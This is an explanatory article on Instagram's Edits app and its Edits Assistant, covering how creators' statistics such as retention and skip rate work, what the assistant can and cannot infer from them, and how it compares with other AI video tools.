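# Edits Assistant, the AI adviser in Instagram's Edits app

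## What is the Edits app, and what do its statistics tell a creator?

Edits is a free phone app for shooting and editing short videos. It comes from Instagram, Meta's photo and video network, and people sign in with their Instagram account. Meta aims it at creators, people who regularly publish videos or posts to build an audience, often for income. A creator can publish the finished video on Instagram as a reel, the network's name for a short video, or export it without a watermark and post it elsewhere. On September 30, 2026, Meta announced Edits Assistant, a chat feature for the app that reads a creator's own Instagram statistics and suggests what to make next. The quality of its advice is limited by what those statistics measure.

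### Origin and purpose

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced Edits on January 19, 2025. TikTok, Instagram's rival in short video, and CapCut, a popular video editing app, had just gone offline in the United States under a federal law aimed at their Chinese parent company, ByteDance. In his post, quoted in iClarified's *Instagram Announces New 'Edits' Video Editing App for iPhone* (2025), Mosseri conceded that there was "a lot going on right now". The interruption was short, and Engadget's *Instagram is rushing out a new video editing app* reported that the announcement came soon after TikTok said it was returning. But CapCut had also disappeared from the American app stores, and MacRumors' *Instagram Unveils 'Edits' App as CapCut Rival* presented Edits as an attempt to fill the gap.

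The shutdown probably explains when Instagram announced Edits better than why it built the app. Instagram first tested concepts with creators in 2024, according to its launch post, *Introducing Edits* (2025). The app was not ready in January 2025. Mosseri spoke of a February release and warned that the first version would be incomplete, while the App Store listing gave March 13. Edits came out on April 22, 2025. Westervelt (2026), who leads the Edits team, recalls in *One Year of Edits* that the team reviewed its work every Friday before launch and often decided that it was not yet good enough.

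Engadget reported that Mosseri described the app as "CapCut, but more for creators than casual video makers". Edits would have a wider range of tools and "probably a smaller addressable audience", and it would offer a place to keep track of ideas instead of offering templates. MacRumors added that the app wasn't aimed at people who edit on desktop computers either. Meta has since added templates, which a user can open to see how another creator built a video, and in June 2026 it previewed a desktop version.

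The launch version had a camera, a frame-accurate timeline, cutout effects and an AI tool that animates still images. Westervelt counts more than 130 additions in the first year, including a teleprompter for reading a script while filming and an Ideas tab that holds notes next to the reels and audio a creator has saved. Edits was already giving personal suggestions before it had a chat assistant. Its inspiration feed adapts to what the creator posts, and the app summarizes comments and generates ideas each week.

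Meta also has a commercial reason to offer all this for free. A creator who edits in CapCut is using a competitor's product. MIDiA Research's *Instagram Edits* argues that people will spend more time in Meta's apps if they can both make and watch videos there, with little need for outside apps.

It is hard to tell how many creators have switched to Edits. The Next Web's *Meta adds an AI assistant and desktop version to its CapCut rival* (2026) reported Meta's figure that more than half of the people watching reels on Instagram see a video made in Edits every day. Meta gave no download numbers. The figure measures exposure, which can be high even if only a small share of reels come from Edits, because many people watch a lot of reels. To use invented numbers, if one reel in every hundred comes from Edits and a viewer watches 70 randomly chosen reels a day, the chance of seeing at least one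 Edits video is about 50%. A few very popular creators using Edits could produce the same result.

### The measures

Instagram calls the statistics it shows creators Insights. *Meta adds AI assistant to Edits* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that the assistant reads "things like follows, views, video retention, likes, and shares". The assistant combines these with the creator's comments, current trends on Instagram and the audience's interests. Meta doesn't mention saves, but the phrase "things like" suggests the list may not be complete, and Instagram's help page includes saves among the statistics for a reel.

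| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Views | How many times the reel played on Instagram |
| Likes | How many likes the reel received |
| Shares | How many times people sent the reel on, for example in a direct message |
| Saves | How many times people stored the reel in their own collection |
| Follows | How many people began to follow the creator from the reel |
| Retention | The percentage of views still running at each moment of the reel |

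A reel's view count can include several views by the same person, so a thousand views may come from five hundred people who each watched twice. Meta's *Instagram Media Insights*, a reference page for outside developers, defines a separate measure, reach, as the estimated number of different users who saw a reel at least once.

Likes, shares and saves tend to rise with audience size, so the raw counts are a poor measure of how well viewers received a video. If one reel gets 50 likes from 1,000 people and another gets 200 likes from 10,000, the second has four times as many likes but a like rate of only 2%, compared with 5% for the first. Mosseri has advised creators to look at likes and shares in proportion to reach, possibly for this reason.

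Meta also warns developers that the data behind these statistics can arrive up to 48 hours late, and it keeps the data for at most two years. The ordinary counts of views, likes and comments leave out activity on paid promotions of the same video. These rules apply to the data Meta supplies to outside software, but they are still a good reason not to read much into a reel's numbers in the first few hours.

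### Reading a retention curve

Retention is the most detailed measure because it tracks viewing from moment to moment. Instagram added a retention chart in August 2025. Website Builder Expert's *What Is Instagram’s New Retention Chart for Reels?* quotes the company's definition, and the last row of the table is based on it. According to guidance reproduced by the trade outlet Social Media Today, the chart's line always slopes downwards, and a flatter line means a more engaged audience.

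The skip rate was introduced with the chart and covers a reel's first three seconds. Meta divides the number of views in which the viewer skipped the reel during that time by the number of initial views. An initial view is the first time the reel starts to play in a session. Creators care about this part of the reel because it contains the hook, the opening seconds or line meant to stop a viewer from scrolling on.

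In a hypothetical example, a creator publishes a 20-second reel and 1,000 people start it, once each. After three seconds, 600 are still watching, and at the end, 250 are.

Retention is therefore 60% at three seconds and 25% at the end, and the skip rate is 400 divided by 1,000, or 40%. Those 400 people left in the first three seconds, and another 350 left during the remaining 17. About 16% of the remaining viewers left each second during the opening, compared with about 5% each second after that. Of the 600 who got past the opening, 250 finished, or roughly 42%. A creator with only these figures would have good reason to look at the opening first.

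The average watch time alone would not have shown this. If viewers left at an even pace within each of the two stretches, the average was about 9.6 seconds. A second invented reel of the same length would also average about 9.6 seconds if 700 people stayed past the opening but only 130 reached the end. The first reel has the weaker opening, while the second loses more viewers later, so a creator would want to change different things in each.

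The curve does not show why viewers left. Some of the 400 early leavers may have found the opening dull, while others may have seen the joke before, had no interest in the subject, disliked the music, or been called away. The end of the curve is ambiguous too, since a viewer who leaves a recipe at second 15 may have already learned what they wanted. Mallah (2025), in *Instagram API Updates for Insights, Content Management, and Collaboration*, writes for Meta that the skip rate "can indicate" how engaging a reel's beginning is. This wording is safer than that of Social Media Today, which took a high skip rate to mean that people did not find the opening engaging.

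Comments sometimes explain why viewers left, but people who swipe away after two seconds rarely write one. A better check is to publish versions of the video that differ only in the opening and compare their retention curves. The Next Web reported that Edits has let creators make several versions of one video for this kind of test since June 2026. But creators don't choose who sees each version, and the comparison is fair only if the audiences are similar.

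### How Instagram chooses who sees a reel

Instagram makes that choice with its recommendation system, the software that selects reels for each viewer. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, updated in November 2025, describes four steps. The system first gathers reels that might interest the viewer, including some from accounts they follow and some similar to reels they recently engaged with. A lightweight model cuts these to about 100. Other models then predict how the viewer would respond to each one. Finally, the system turns these predictions into a score for each reel and shows the highest-scoring reels sooner.

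Many of the predictions are about behaviour that creators also see in their Insights. The system estimates whether a viewer will stop watching within three seconds, and whether they will watch more of the reel than 95% of users who watched reels of that length. It also estimates how likely they are to comment, share the reel or follow its creator. Its inputs include how often other people watched the reel for at least three seconds and how many followers the reel has already brought in. A reel with a weak opening can therefore lose future viewers as well as the ones who skipped it.

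Meta gives no weights for these predictions and notes that the models and their inputs change frequently. Social Media Today reported a rough ranking that Mosseri gave in January 2025. He said that watch time, likes and "sends" (shares to other people) matter most, with likes counting slightly more for reaching existing followers and sends slightly more for reaching strangers. That advice is now almost two years old. In Pitch's later *How Instagram ranks posts*, Mosseri explains that a new post goes first to a fairly small group and then to more people if the group responds well. He likens this to an audition but cautions that the word simplifies the process.

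This makes a creator's numbers harder to interpret. Views depend partly on the video and partly on how widely the system distributed it, which depends on how early viewers behaved. Distribution can also affect retention. A successful reel may reach people who are less interested in its subject, and retention may then fall even though the video hasn't changed.

### Trial reels and trending audio

Creators can test an idea with a trial reel, which Instagram shows first to people who do not follow the creator. The reel stays off the creator's profile unless the creator later shares it with everyone. Instagram's *Trial reels* (2024) presents the feature as a way to try something new without worrying about boring or annoying followers. After about 24 hours, the creator sees the first figures and a comparison with their earlier trials. The creator can also let Instagram share the reel with followers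 automatically if it does well, based on views in the first 72 hours.

A trial is useful evidence of how new people respond, but followers may have different tastes. Followers can also still come across the reel in a direct message or on a page of reels with the same audio, so the trial audience may not be entirely new people.

Those audio pages matter because people on Instagram reuse sounds much as they reuse joke formats. Trending audio is a song or sound clip that many creators are currently putting in their reels. A viewer who likes a clip can tap it and use it in their own video, and the recommendation system predicts how likely they are to do so. Edits has had an inspiration feed of reels with trending audio since launch. A popular clip may still not help a particular creator, because it may not suit their video or viewers may have tired of it by the time the video appears.

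### Chat assistants

Creators have to interpret the charts in Edits themselves, though they can now also ask a chat assistant. Such assistants generally run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. The developer can add other material to the user's question, such as a table of retention figures, so that the answer draws on it. The answer is usually fluent, and it can include a confident explanation of why 400 people stopped watching a reel even when the figures don't show the reason.

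## What did Meta launch, and what can the assistant do?

A creator can ask Edits Assistant why a reel did well or badly, what their successful videos have in common and what to film next. It can also draft parts of the next video, including the hook, caption and script, but the creator still has to film and edit. Meta released it in the United States on September 30, 2026, sixteen weeks after previewing it.

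### From preview to release

Meta previewed the assistant on June 10, 2026, at an invitation-only event for creators in Los Angeles. It released several other Edits features the same day. *Meta’s Edits app is getting an AI assistant and a desktop version* (2026) listed expanded audience insights and a "Beta" tab for experiments among the tools arriving immediately, but called the assistant "upcoming". Dragomir, writing for Net Influencer, said the new insights were demographic breakdowns and the times of day when engagement peaks. Meta was still testing the assistant with people who had attended the event.

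Most creators had to wait until the autumn at the earliest to use the assistant. Hypebeast's headline, *Meta's Edits App Now Has an AI Assistant*, was therefore wrong, and Somatirtha's *Meta Edits Gets Desktop Version and Creator Assistant for Users* also treated the assistant as part of the June update. Articles from June describe a test version or Meta's plans, so they are weak evidence of what the released assistant does.

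According to Dragomir, Meta said in June that content made with Edits had a 10% higher save rate and a 2% higher reshare rate than other content. These figures predate the assistant's release, so they can't measure its effect. They may not measure the effect of Edits either, because people who install a separate editing app may already put more work into their videos.

Brett Westervelt announced the release on Instagram's website for creators. The feature may not have reached every American user that day. Hutchinson wrote on September 30 that users would "soon" be able to open it, and a day later El Khyat (2026) reported in *Instagram built an AI that will literally tell you what to post* that Meta had started rolling it out.

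Early October coverage gave no release date for other countries. In *Instagram Edits新增AI助理，影片成效怎麼問才有用？*, 林 (2026) noted that Instagram had announced neither a release date for Taiwan nor support for Traditional Chinese in the assistant, although Edits itself supports the language. Language support also matters in the United States, where a creator who films in Spanish needs an assistant that can interpret Spanish comments and write a usable Spanish script. The assistant is free up to a daily prompt limit, and Meta plans to offer more use through its Meta One subscriptions.

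### One request, step by step

To begin, the creator taps the chat icon in the lower right of the Edits screen and types a question in everyday language. El Khyat gives "Why did this Reel work?" as an example. Suppose a baker asks this about a reel on flatbread, with these invented figures:

| Measure | Flatbread reel | Baker's typical reel |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| New followers | 80 | 20 |
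| New followers per 100 views | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shares | 600 | 50 |
| Shares per 100 views | 3 | 1 |

The assistant can start with the account's own statistics. The flatbread reel brought in four times as many followers as usual, but it also had four times as many views, so viewers followed the baker at the usual rate. But they shared the reel at three times the usual rate. The baker could also work this out from Insights.

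The assistant's other sources could help explain the higher rate. The comments might show that people were sending the recipe to friends who had just bought a pizza oven. If flatbread was popular across Instagram that week, the trend may be part of the reason. The audience's interests might show whether the baker's viewers generally like quick recipes. In the description Hutchinson quotes, Meta doesn't explain how the assistant weighs these sources when they suggest different explanations.

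A careful answer would include the higher sharing rate as a fact and the reason for it as a guess, since Instagram may have shown the reel early on to people who share a lot of videos.

The baker can then ask a follow-up question, which is the main advantage of a chat over a page of charts. 林 recommends asking the assistant which videos it compared, what period and data it used, and where it had too little data. The baker can check these details against Insights much more easily than an answer containing only the claim that viewers love authentic content.

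### Explaining results

Another of El Khyat's sample questions is "Why did everyone leave this one after three seconds?" To answer it, the assistant would need information about what was on screen and what the creator was saying at that moment.

It is unclear how much information the assistant has about a video's content. The inputs Meta lists don't include the video's images or speech. But the assistant must have some information about each video's subject, because in Meta's example, described below, it distinguishes cooking videos from others on the same account. That information could come from captions, comments, automatic labels or analysis of the video itself. A caption may be enough to identify a cooking video, but it probably won't mention that the cook spent the first three seconds adjusting the camera.

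A creator can get some idea of whether the assistant has information about a video's opening by asking it to describe the opening before asking why people left. The test works best with a detail that the caption and comments don't mention, such as the color of a bowl. If the assistant gets the detail wrong or can't answer, its explanation of the early exits is probably a guess based on the numbers and general advice about hooks. Even if it answers correctly, viewers could have left for a reason unrelated to what was on the screen.

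### Finding patterns over time

The assistant can also look for patterns across many videos, and Meta says it can find patterns that are "hard to see from the metrics alone". This may be more useful than explaining a single reel, which can do well by luck. Doing it by hand is tedious because a creator with a hundred videos has to sort them by subject, length or style before comparing them.

Meta's example is a food creator, @turnipvegan, who tested the assistant. According to 林, the creator learned from it that videos about building a greenhouse in the desert were doing better than the cooking videos. That could be a good reason for a food account to change what it posts. But the announcement doesn't say how large the difference was or what period the comparison covered, and the number of videos also matters.

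Suppose an account has nine cooking reels with 8,000 views each and three greenhouse reels with 4,000, 5,000 and 60,000 views. The greenhouse reels average 23,000 views, nearly three times the cooking average, but only because of one hit. The other two did worse than every cooking reel. An assistant that reported only the averages would mislead the creator, even though its numbers were accurate. A creator can check by asking for the individual results, or at least the median, which is 5,000 for the greenhouse reels.

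Even a consistent difference doesn't show what viewers liked. 林 asks whether the attraction is the subject, the person's experience or the way the creator presents it. A greenhouse project is also a continuing story, and people may come back to see whether the building survives the next storm. If so, the creator might do equally well with a cooking project that runs over several episodes, and wouldn't need to give up food. The creator could test this by making a few videos of that kind and comparing them with the ordinary recipes.

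*Meta Introduces A New AI Assistant For Its Instagram Creators* (Tate, 2026) describes the guidance as based on the creator's audience and "best-performing content". Finding patterns also requires looking at the videos that did badly. If a creator's ten best reels all open with a question, but the ten worst do too, the opening probably doesn't explain why the best ones did well. 林 suggests comparing two videos on the same subject, which helps with this, especially if one did well and the other did badly.

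### Proposing ideas

El Khyat considers "What should I post next?" the most important question a creator can ask the assistant. Edits generated ideas each week before the assistant launched. In a chat, the creator can also reject an idea, explain why and add conditions, such as having no budget or only an hour to film.

The assistant bases its ideas on the creator's past results and on what is popular on Instagram. In June, The Next Web reported that it could recommend topics based on performance trends. Past results cover only what the creator has already tried. For example, @turnipvegan's statistics could show the greenhouse's appeal only after the first greenhouse video. For subjects new to the account, the assistant has to rely on trends, audience interests and its language model's general knowledge, so its suggestions are less personal.

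The statistics don't include the creator's reasons for posting either. For a business that wants customer inquiries, for example, 林 recommends recording inquiries and direct messages alongside view counts. A cabinetmaker might get three orders from a video with 2,000 views and none from a joke video with 50,000. Unless the cabinetmaker mentions the orders, the assistant could reasonably suggest more jokes.

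### Hooks, captions and audio

Of the things the assistant helps write, hooks have the most direct measure of success, the skip rate. 林 proposes asking the assistant for two openings for the next video and, for each, the earlier video it draws on and the difference it is meant to test. The creator then has a specific prediction to check. Publishing time, length, subject and audience may also change, so 林 recommends recording these and collecting results from several videos before drawing a conclusion.

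Captions are harder to judge because none of the measures Meta names shows whether anyone read them. When a reel with a long caption does well, the assistant has little evidence of whether the caption helped or hurt unless people mention it in their comments. Its caption suggestions therefore probably depend more on general writing advice than on the creator's own results.

The assistant also recommends trending audio. The app's inspiration feed already shows popular clips, so the new part would be choosing ones that suit a particular creator. The coverage doesn't explain how the assistant chooses. It could match clips to the creator's usual subjects and audience, or just repeat the most popular ones. A creator could find out by asking why it picked a clip and comparing its suggestions with the feed.

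### Drafting scripts

A script is the longest text that the coverage says the assistant can write. The assistant could use performance data to structure the script. For example, if viewers of a creator's tutorials usually leave during the list of ingredients, the assistant could move the list to the caption and start with the cooking.

The assistant can't use retention figures to check facts in a script, such as how long dough needs to rise or what a product costs. A language model can still supply a plausible but wrong number, and a viewer who follows the recipe may discover the mistake before the creator does. 林 advises creators to check the people, products, prices and conditions of use in a script line by line. This takes a few minutes for a short video, but a creator who doesn't know the subject well may miss errors.

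### What Meta has not explained

The launch reports by 林, Begeek (*L’IA d’Instagram vous explique pourquoi vos vidéos marchent*, 2026) and El Khyat don't name the language model behind the assistant or give an error rate. The model's name would be of limited use to a creator, since the quality of the answers also depends on the data and instructions Meta gives the model. An error rate would be more useful, but it would have to separate two kinds of mistake.

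The assistant could get a fact wrong, for example by naming the wrong reel as the most shared of the month. Meta could easily measure how often this happens by asking the assistant many questions whose answers are in Insights and counting the mistakes. The assistant could also get the facts right but the explanation wrong. This is much harder to measure because usually nobody knows why a video did well. Meta could run experiments in which creators change one thing at a time, but these would cover only a few of the assistant's explanations.

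It is also unclear how far back the assistant's data goes and how recent it is. Outside developers can face a delay in getting data, but that may not apply to a tool built by Meta. Until Meta explains this, a creator who asks about yesterday's reel should check the answer's numbers against Insights.

It is also unclear whether the assistant has any access to Instagram's recommendation system. In the descriptions that the press quotes, Meta hasn't claimed that the assistant knows why the system promoted a reel, though El Khyat's line that "the algorithm is becoming your content strategist" could give that impression. Trends and audience interests may come from some of the same data that the recommendation system uses, but Meta does not list the system's predictions or scores for a reel among the assistant's inputs. The assistant probably infers an explanation from a reel's results, much as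 a human consultant would, but with more data and in less time.

### Research and creative choices

In a statement that Begeek gives in French, Westervelt says that the assistant does the research and the creator makes the creative choices. He adds that Meta developed the feature with a group of creators, who most often asked for a tool that handles the analysis without making editing decisions for them. Diaz (2026), in *'Edits Assistant' on Instagram helps users stay creative and reach others*, also tells readers that they remain in creative control.

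This is accurate about the final decision, since the creator can ignore every suggestion and still chooses what to film and publish. But the assistant does more than research. Finding out which openings kept people watching is research, while writing the next opening or a script is creative work, even if the creator rejects some of it. Meta's description of the assistant as a "creative partner" in the same announcement is more accurate.

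How much of the work is the creator's own depends on how they use the assistant. One creator might ask which subjects do well and write everything themselves. Another might ask for an idea, accept the first one and read the assistant's script from the teleprompter in Edits. Both make the final choices, but in the second case the assistant supplies the idea and the words. Suggestions can also influence a creator who writes their own script, because it is easier to choose among three suggested ideas than to think of a fourth. Hutchinson worries that this could dilute a creator's originality.

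Competition is a likely reason Meta added writing help, even if creators mainly wanted help with analysis. The Next Web described the goal in June as keeping creators in Meta's apps when they might otherwise brainstorm with tools such as ChatGPT. Without writing help in Edits, a creator who learned there that their openings were weak would have to go to a competitor for help with a new one. Westervelt had also written in April that Edits was meant to support creators' "entire creative process", which includes writing.

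Creators can ask the assistant for analysis without asking it to write anything. They can also write down their own idea before opening the chat, then ask the assistant to assess it against their past results. Even if the assistant changes their mind, they will know what they would have made without it.

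## How does it differ from other AI tools for video creators?

Most AI tools for video creators advise on what to make, cut existing footage, or generate new pictures, sounds or effects. Edits Assistant is mainly an adviser, although it also drafts text. Meta also offers tools for cutting and generating, several of which it released between August and November 2026. Meta's closest equivalent to Edits Assistant is an adviser for Facebook.

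### Facebook's creator assistant

Meta's creator assistant is a chat in the dashboard where Facebook creators find their statistics. Meta released it first in the United States, Canada and India in early June 2026, about a week before it previewed Edits Assistant. Meta's *Introducing Creator Assistant, Plus More Languages For AI Translations on Facebook* suggests asking why one reel did better than the rest, or how the audience has changed over time. Creators can ask follow-up questions. For new ideas, the assistant draws on trending audio, cultural moments and content styles that are doing well on Facebook.

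The two assistants answer mostly the same questions, but from different data. According to Meta's announcement, the Facebook assistant bases its answers on a creator's "own specific Facebook presence". However, *Meta updates creator assistant chatbot* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the assistant as offering guidance on opportunities across Facebook and Instagram. Meta may have widened the assistant's scope after June, or the article may describe it loosely.

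The difference matters to anyone who posts the same videos on both networks. Suppose a plumber's repair tutorials do well on Facebook, where many followers own old houses, but badly on Instagram, where most followers rent. An assistant with only the Facebook figures would probably suggest more tutorials, while Edits Assistant might suggest something else. Each suggestion could be right for its own network.

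Meta also says the Facebook assistant learns a creator's goals, such as a larger audience, more engagement or more income, and adjusts its recommendations to suit them. Creators might then not have to repeat their goals in every conversation, but they would still have to tell the assistant about any sales made outside Facebook.

On November 2, Hutchinson reported several new features. The assistant can now alert creators to trends in their subject area without being asked, turn an idea into a storyboard and shot list, and comment on an uploaded draft before the creator posts it. It can also pick out relevant questions from viewers and write replies in the creator's voice.

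The draft review goes furthest beyond what Meta described when it launched Edits Assistant. A draft has no views or retention curve yet, so useful feedback has to come from the video itself, perhaps together with the results of earlier posts. Such feedback could help a creator fix a slow opening before posting. But it is a prediction, and the creator can't check it against Insights until the video is posted. It is unclear how much information Edits Assistant has about what happens in a video.

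Hutchinson calls the replies "automated", which could suggest that the software posts them without the creator seeing them. Meta's *Your Creator Tools, Reimagined* (2026) describes a similar feature that lets the creator edit and approve each reply before posting it. If the November feature works the same way, the software writes the replies and the creator decides whether to post them.

That earlier description, from June 24, referred to a new version of Facebook Creator Studio, a separate app with the assistant built in. The app opens with the day's priorities, including how the latest post is doing and which comments need a reply. In June, Meta was building it with a small group of creators and had a waiting list for others. The newsletter tahoor listed the app as available on iOS in the United States and Canada in August.

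### Advisers from YouTube and TikTok

The Next Web called this kind of assistant "table stakes" in the competition for creators, meaning that a network now needs one just to keep up. It cited the AI-powered Inspiration tab in YouTube Studio, where creators manage their channels, and TikTok's creative assistant. YouTube Studio also has a chat adviser.

The Next Web's list of similar tools shows that Meta's idea is not unusual. It doesn't show whether Meta's version is better, because the article doesn't compare the quality of the tools' suggestions or the data behind them. The one difference the article identifies is that Meta put its Instagram adviser in the editing app instead of the social network. A creator can ask about weak openings and then fix the next one in the same app, which is convenient but doesn't make the advice more accurate.

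For most creators, the choice between these advisers depends on where they publish. Someone whose audience is on YouTube gains little from an analysis of an Instagram account they rarely use. The choice is harder for a creator with large audiences on several networks, because an adviser that reads one network's statistics can't explain why a video did well on another.

### What private statistics add

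A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can suggest hooks, write scripts and discuss ideas without any connection to Instagram, but it starts without the creator's private statistics. These include a reel's skip rate, its retention curve and the number of followers it brought in. Anyone can usually see the views, likes and comments on a public reel.

Two reels can have the same public numbers even if one loses its viewers in the opening and the other in the middle. A chatbot that had only those numbers couldn't tell the reels apart, and might give both creators the same advice about hooks.

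Edits Assistant gets the private figures automatically. It also draws on current Instagram trends and the audience's interests, which a creator can't fully reconstruct from Insights. A chatbot with web search could find articles about trends, but only after someone has noticed the trends and written about them.

### Pasting figures into a chatbot

A creator can close much of this gap by copying figures from Insights into a chatbot. Suppose a potter lists the skip rates of eight reels and notes what each one showed in its opening shot:

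| Opening shot | Skip rates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Finished pot | 31%, 33%, 35%, 37% | 34% |
| Wet clay on the wheel | 41%, 44%, 47%, 52% | 45.5% |

Every reel that opened on a finished pot kept more viewers than any reel that opened on wet clay. A chatbot can find this pattern in seconds, and the potter can check it just as quickly. The comparison depends on the note about the opening shot, which isn't an Instagram statistic. The potter could also add columns for sales, filming time or the cost of materials.

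The potter also knows exactly what data the chatbot received. With Edits Assistant, a creator has to ask which videos and dates an answer covers, then trust the reply or check it. Even with a pasted table, though, a chatbot can misread a column or explain a difference too confidently.

The chatbot's lack of context is a bigger problem. If the potter had published the clay videos as trial reels and the others normally, the clay videos would have gone first to strangers, who may skip more often regardless of the opening. The chatbot can't account for this unless the potter mentions it, but Meta records which reels were trials and could give its own assistant that information.

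Copying also takes time. A creator who records six figures for each of 40 reels has to copy 240 numbers, and the table is out of date as soon as the next reel appears. A retention curve is harder to copy because it is a chart. The creator could write down the percentages at three seconds, halfway and the end, or upload a screenshot to a chatbot that accepts images and check that it read the curve correctly.

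Outside software can do some of this copying because Meta supplies Instagram statistics to developers, with the delays and two-year limit described earlier. It's worth checking which measures a tool collects, because an export without skip rates won't help a creator much with openings.

Pasting works best for a specific question about a modest number of videos. It is also practical for comparing networks, because the creator can put Instagram, YouTube and TikTok figures in one conversation. The networks may define a view differently, so comparing each video with the creator's usual result on the same network is safer than comparing raw view counts. Edits Assistant is less work for a quick question about last week's reel.

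### First Draft

A creator who learns that an opening is too slow still has to shorten it. First Draft, which Instagram released in August 2026 as part of the usual process of making a reel in its app, makes a first cut of the reel. According to *Instagram First Draft Auto-Edits Reels In Seconds* (Houghton, 2026), a creator can select clips from the phone's gallery or film in the app, then tap the First Draft button.

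Houghton reports that the tool mainly uses audio and motion detection to find dead air, and that it doesn't rely on generative AI. It trims those gaps and joins what is left. The creator can then restore or rearrange clips and add music, text and effects. The tool is free and was available only on iOS at launch, though Houghton expected an Android version.

*Instagram launches First Draft for Reels* (Hutchinson, 2026) goes further and credits the tool with picking out the best parts of each clip. In the statement quoted in the article, Instagram says only that First Draft "cuts the pauses and trims down your clips". Cutting pauses is much easier than choosing the best moments. If a comedian waits two seconds before a punchline, the silence may be what makes the joke work, and a tool that detects pauses could remove it. Every change is reversible, so the comedian can restore the pause if they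 notice it is missing.

Neither article describes First Draft as using a creator's past results. If it doesn't use them, it would trim the same clips the same way for a creator whose viewers like long, quiet shots and for one whose viewers leave after two seconds. A creator could ask Edits Assistant which pacing has worked before, then adjust First Draft's cut by hand.

### Edits for Mac and AI agents

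Meta released the desktop version of Edits for Mac on November 5, 2026. The larger screen fits a timeline with several video and audio tracks. *Instagram Edits schafft den Sprung auf den Mac* (Bergmann, 2026) also lists color correction, unlimited automatic captions and keyboard shortcuts that users can match to another editing program. Creators can publish directly to Instagram, including as a trial reel, or export in up to 4K without a watermark.

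The Mac app also accepts instructions from AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out a task in several steps. They connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets an AI program use another application's functions. Westervelt explains in *Edits launches for MacOS* (Hutchinson, 2026) that users can enable MCP in the settings.

TecStudio's *Instagram Edits no Mac permite usar qualquer IA como coprodutor de vídeo* (2026) describes an example from Meta in which a creator asks Muse, Meta's own AI agent, to make a rough cut from a video in the downloads folder. Muse assembles it with the editing functions in Edits. The creator then opens the project, makes changes by hand, and can go back to the agent at any point. Creators can also use any other agent that supports MCP.

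Edits Assistant gives advice, whereas an agent on the Mac could make the edit itself. If a cook's viewers leave during the list of ingredients, the assistant might suggest starting with the finished dish, and the agent could move that shot to the front. TecStudio says agents have access to the editing tools but doesn't mention account statistics, so the cook may have to pass the advice on. Typing "start with the last shot and remove the ingredient list" would be enough, and the cook could reject the suggestion first.

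Agents can save the most time on instructions with a clear result, such as removing failed takes. An instruction like "make it funnier" is harder to carry out and check. The creator still has to watch the whole cut, since an agent could follow the request but also remove a sentence the next scene depends on.

In June, The Next Web reported that Meta promised seamless syncing of projects between the phone and the Mac, but at release users couldn't start a project on one device and continue it on the other. Saved audio and text styles do carry over, according to TecStudio. Meta is working on shared projects and has promised weekly updates to the Mac app.

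TecStudio also reported that Meta had not said whether the Mac app was free. It is free, as Westervelt says in his statement and Levytam (2026) reports in *Instagram Launches Free Edits App for Mac With 4K Exports*. An agent from another company may have its own charges.

Eddie AI, an AI video editing service, works the same way as Edits. In August, gen-ai.news' *You Can Now Run Eddie AI as an MCP Server* (2026) reported that users could run it inside Claude or ChatGPT. It offers about 100 functions, including transcripts, soundbite selection, captions and export to professional editing software. In ChatGPT, a finished edit appears in the conversation as a playable video. Eddie AI also introduced pay-as-you-go pricing, which the company says can be up to 50% cheaper depending on use.

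In one chat, a creator could paste in retention figures, discuss a new structure and have Eddie AI make the cut. This covers more of the work than Edits Assistant does, but the creator has to supply the figures and connect Eddie AI.

YouTube plans a conversational editor that would let creators ask for changes in ordinary language. Edits for Mac already allows this through an agent, but the creator has to connect it first.

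### Tools that generate new material

Edits itself includes some generative tools. It launched with image animation, and in December 2025 Instagram added AI effects that a user can apply to a particular person or object in a video. On Facebook, Meta offers AI translations of reels that imitate the creator's voice and can match the lip movements to the new language. These tools change what viewers see or hear, while Edits Assistant affects a video only if the creator acts on its advice.

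On November 9, 2026, Instagram added Effect Builder, a web tool that makes visual effects from a written description. According to *Instagram launches visual effects creator for Edits* (Hutchinson, 2026), users can also upload a photo as a style reference, from which Meta AI takes qualities such as color, lighting and texture. They can then change individual settings, preview the effect on their own photos and submit it. Once Instagram approves the effect, other people can use it in Stories, Instagram's posts that disappear after 24 hours.

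Effect Builder carries the Edits name but has little to do with the assistant's work on reels. Someone might use it to give a photo the look of an old film poster, but it doesn't assess whether the creator's audience likes that look. Anyone can use the finished effect, so it could become popular without bringing its maker many viewers.

YouTube's counterpart for Shorts, its short videos, is Effect Maker. Google's *Get started with Effect Maker* explains that users can create effects, including interactive ones, by uploading images, adding filters and adjusting the result. Eligible creators can use the published effects when they record. Building an effect from parts gives the maker detailed control but takes more work than typing a description.

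### The tools side by side

| Tool | What it works from | Main job | Availability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits Assistant | Instagram statistics, comments, trends and audience interests | Advises | US, from September 30, 2026 | Free up to a daily limit |
| Facebook's creator assistant | Facebook statistics and trends; uploaded drafts | Advises | US, Canada and India at launch in June 2026 | – |
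| YouTube's Inspiration tab and TikTok's creative assistant | – | Advise | Available by June 2026 | – |
| ChatGPT with pasted figures | Whatever the creator supplies | Advises; can edit through Eddie AI | Available | Free and paid versions; Eddie AI has pay-as-you-go pricing |
| First Draft | Selected clips | Edits | iOS at launch in August 2026 | Free |
| Edits for Mac with an agent | Footage and instructions | Edits | Mac, from November 5, 2026 | App free; agent may cost extra |
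| YouTube's conversational editor | Footage and instructions | Edits | Planned | – |
| Effect Builder | Written description and optional style photo | Generates effects | Web, from November 9, 2026 | – |

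## Does the advice help a creator reach more people?

No public evidence yet shows that Edits Assistant helps creators reach more people. Press coverage up to early December 2026 contains no measurement of its effect on reach, from Meta or an independent tester. In the launch statement that Hutchinson quoted, Meta claimed that the assistant can find patterns in a creator's past performance, and Meta's @turnipvegan example is also about old videos. Testing the advice would require measuring the reach of videos made after the creator received it.

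### The save and reshare figures

The June figures that The Next Web reported for Edits videos, a 10% higher save rate and a 2% higher reshare rate, predate the assistant's release. These differences are relative, so if other videos got 10 saves per 1,000 views, Edits videos would get 11.

Creators who choose Edits may also differ from others, and that alone could explain the higher save rate. For illustration, suppose that committed creators get 12 saves per 1,000 views and casual creators get 8, whichever app they use. If committed creators account for three quarters of the views of Edits videos but only half the views of other videos, Edits videos will average 11 saves per 1,000 views and other videos 10. That is the whole 10% difference, even though the app has no effect.

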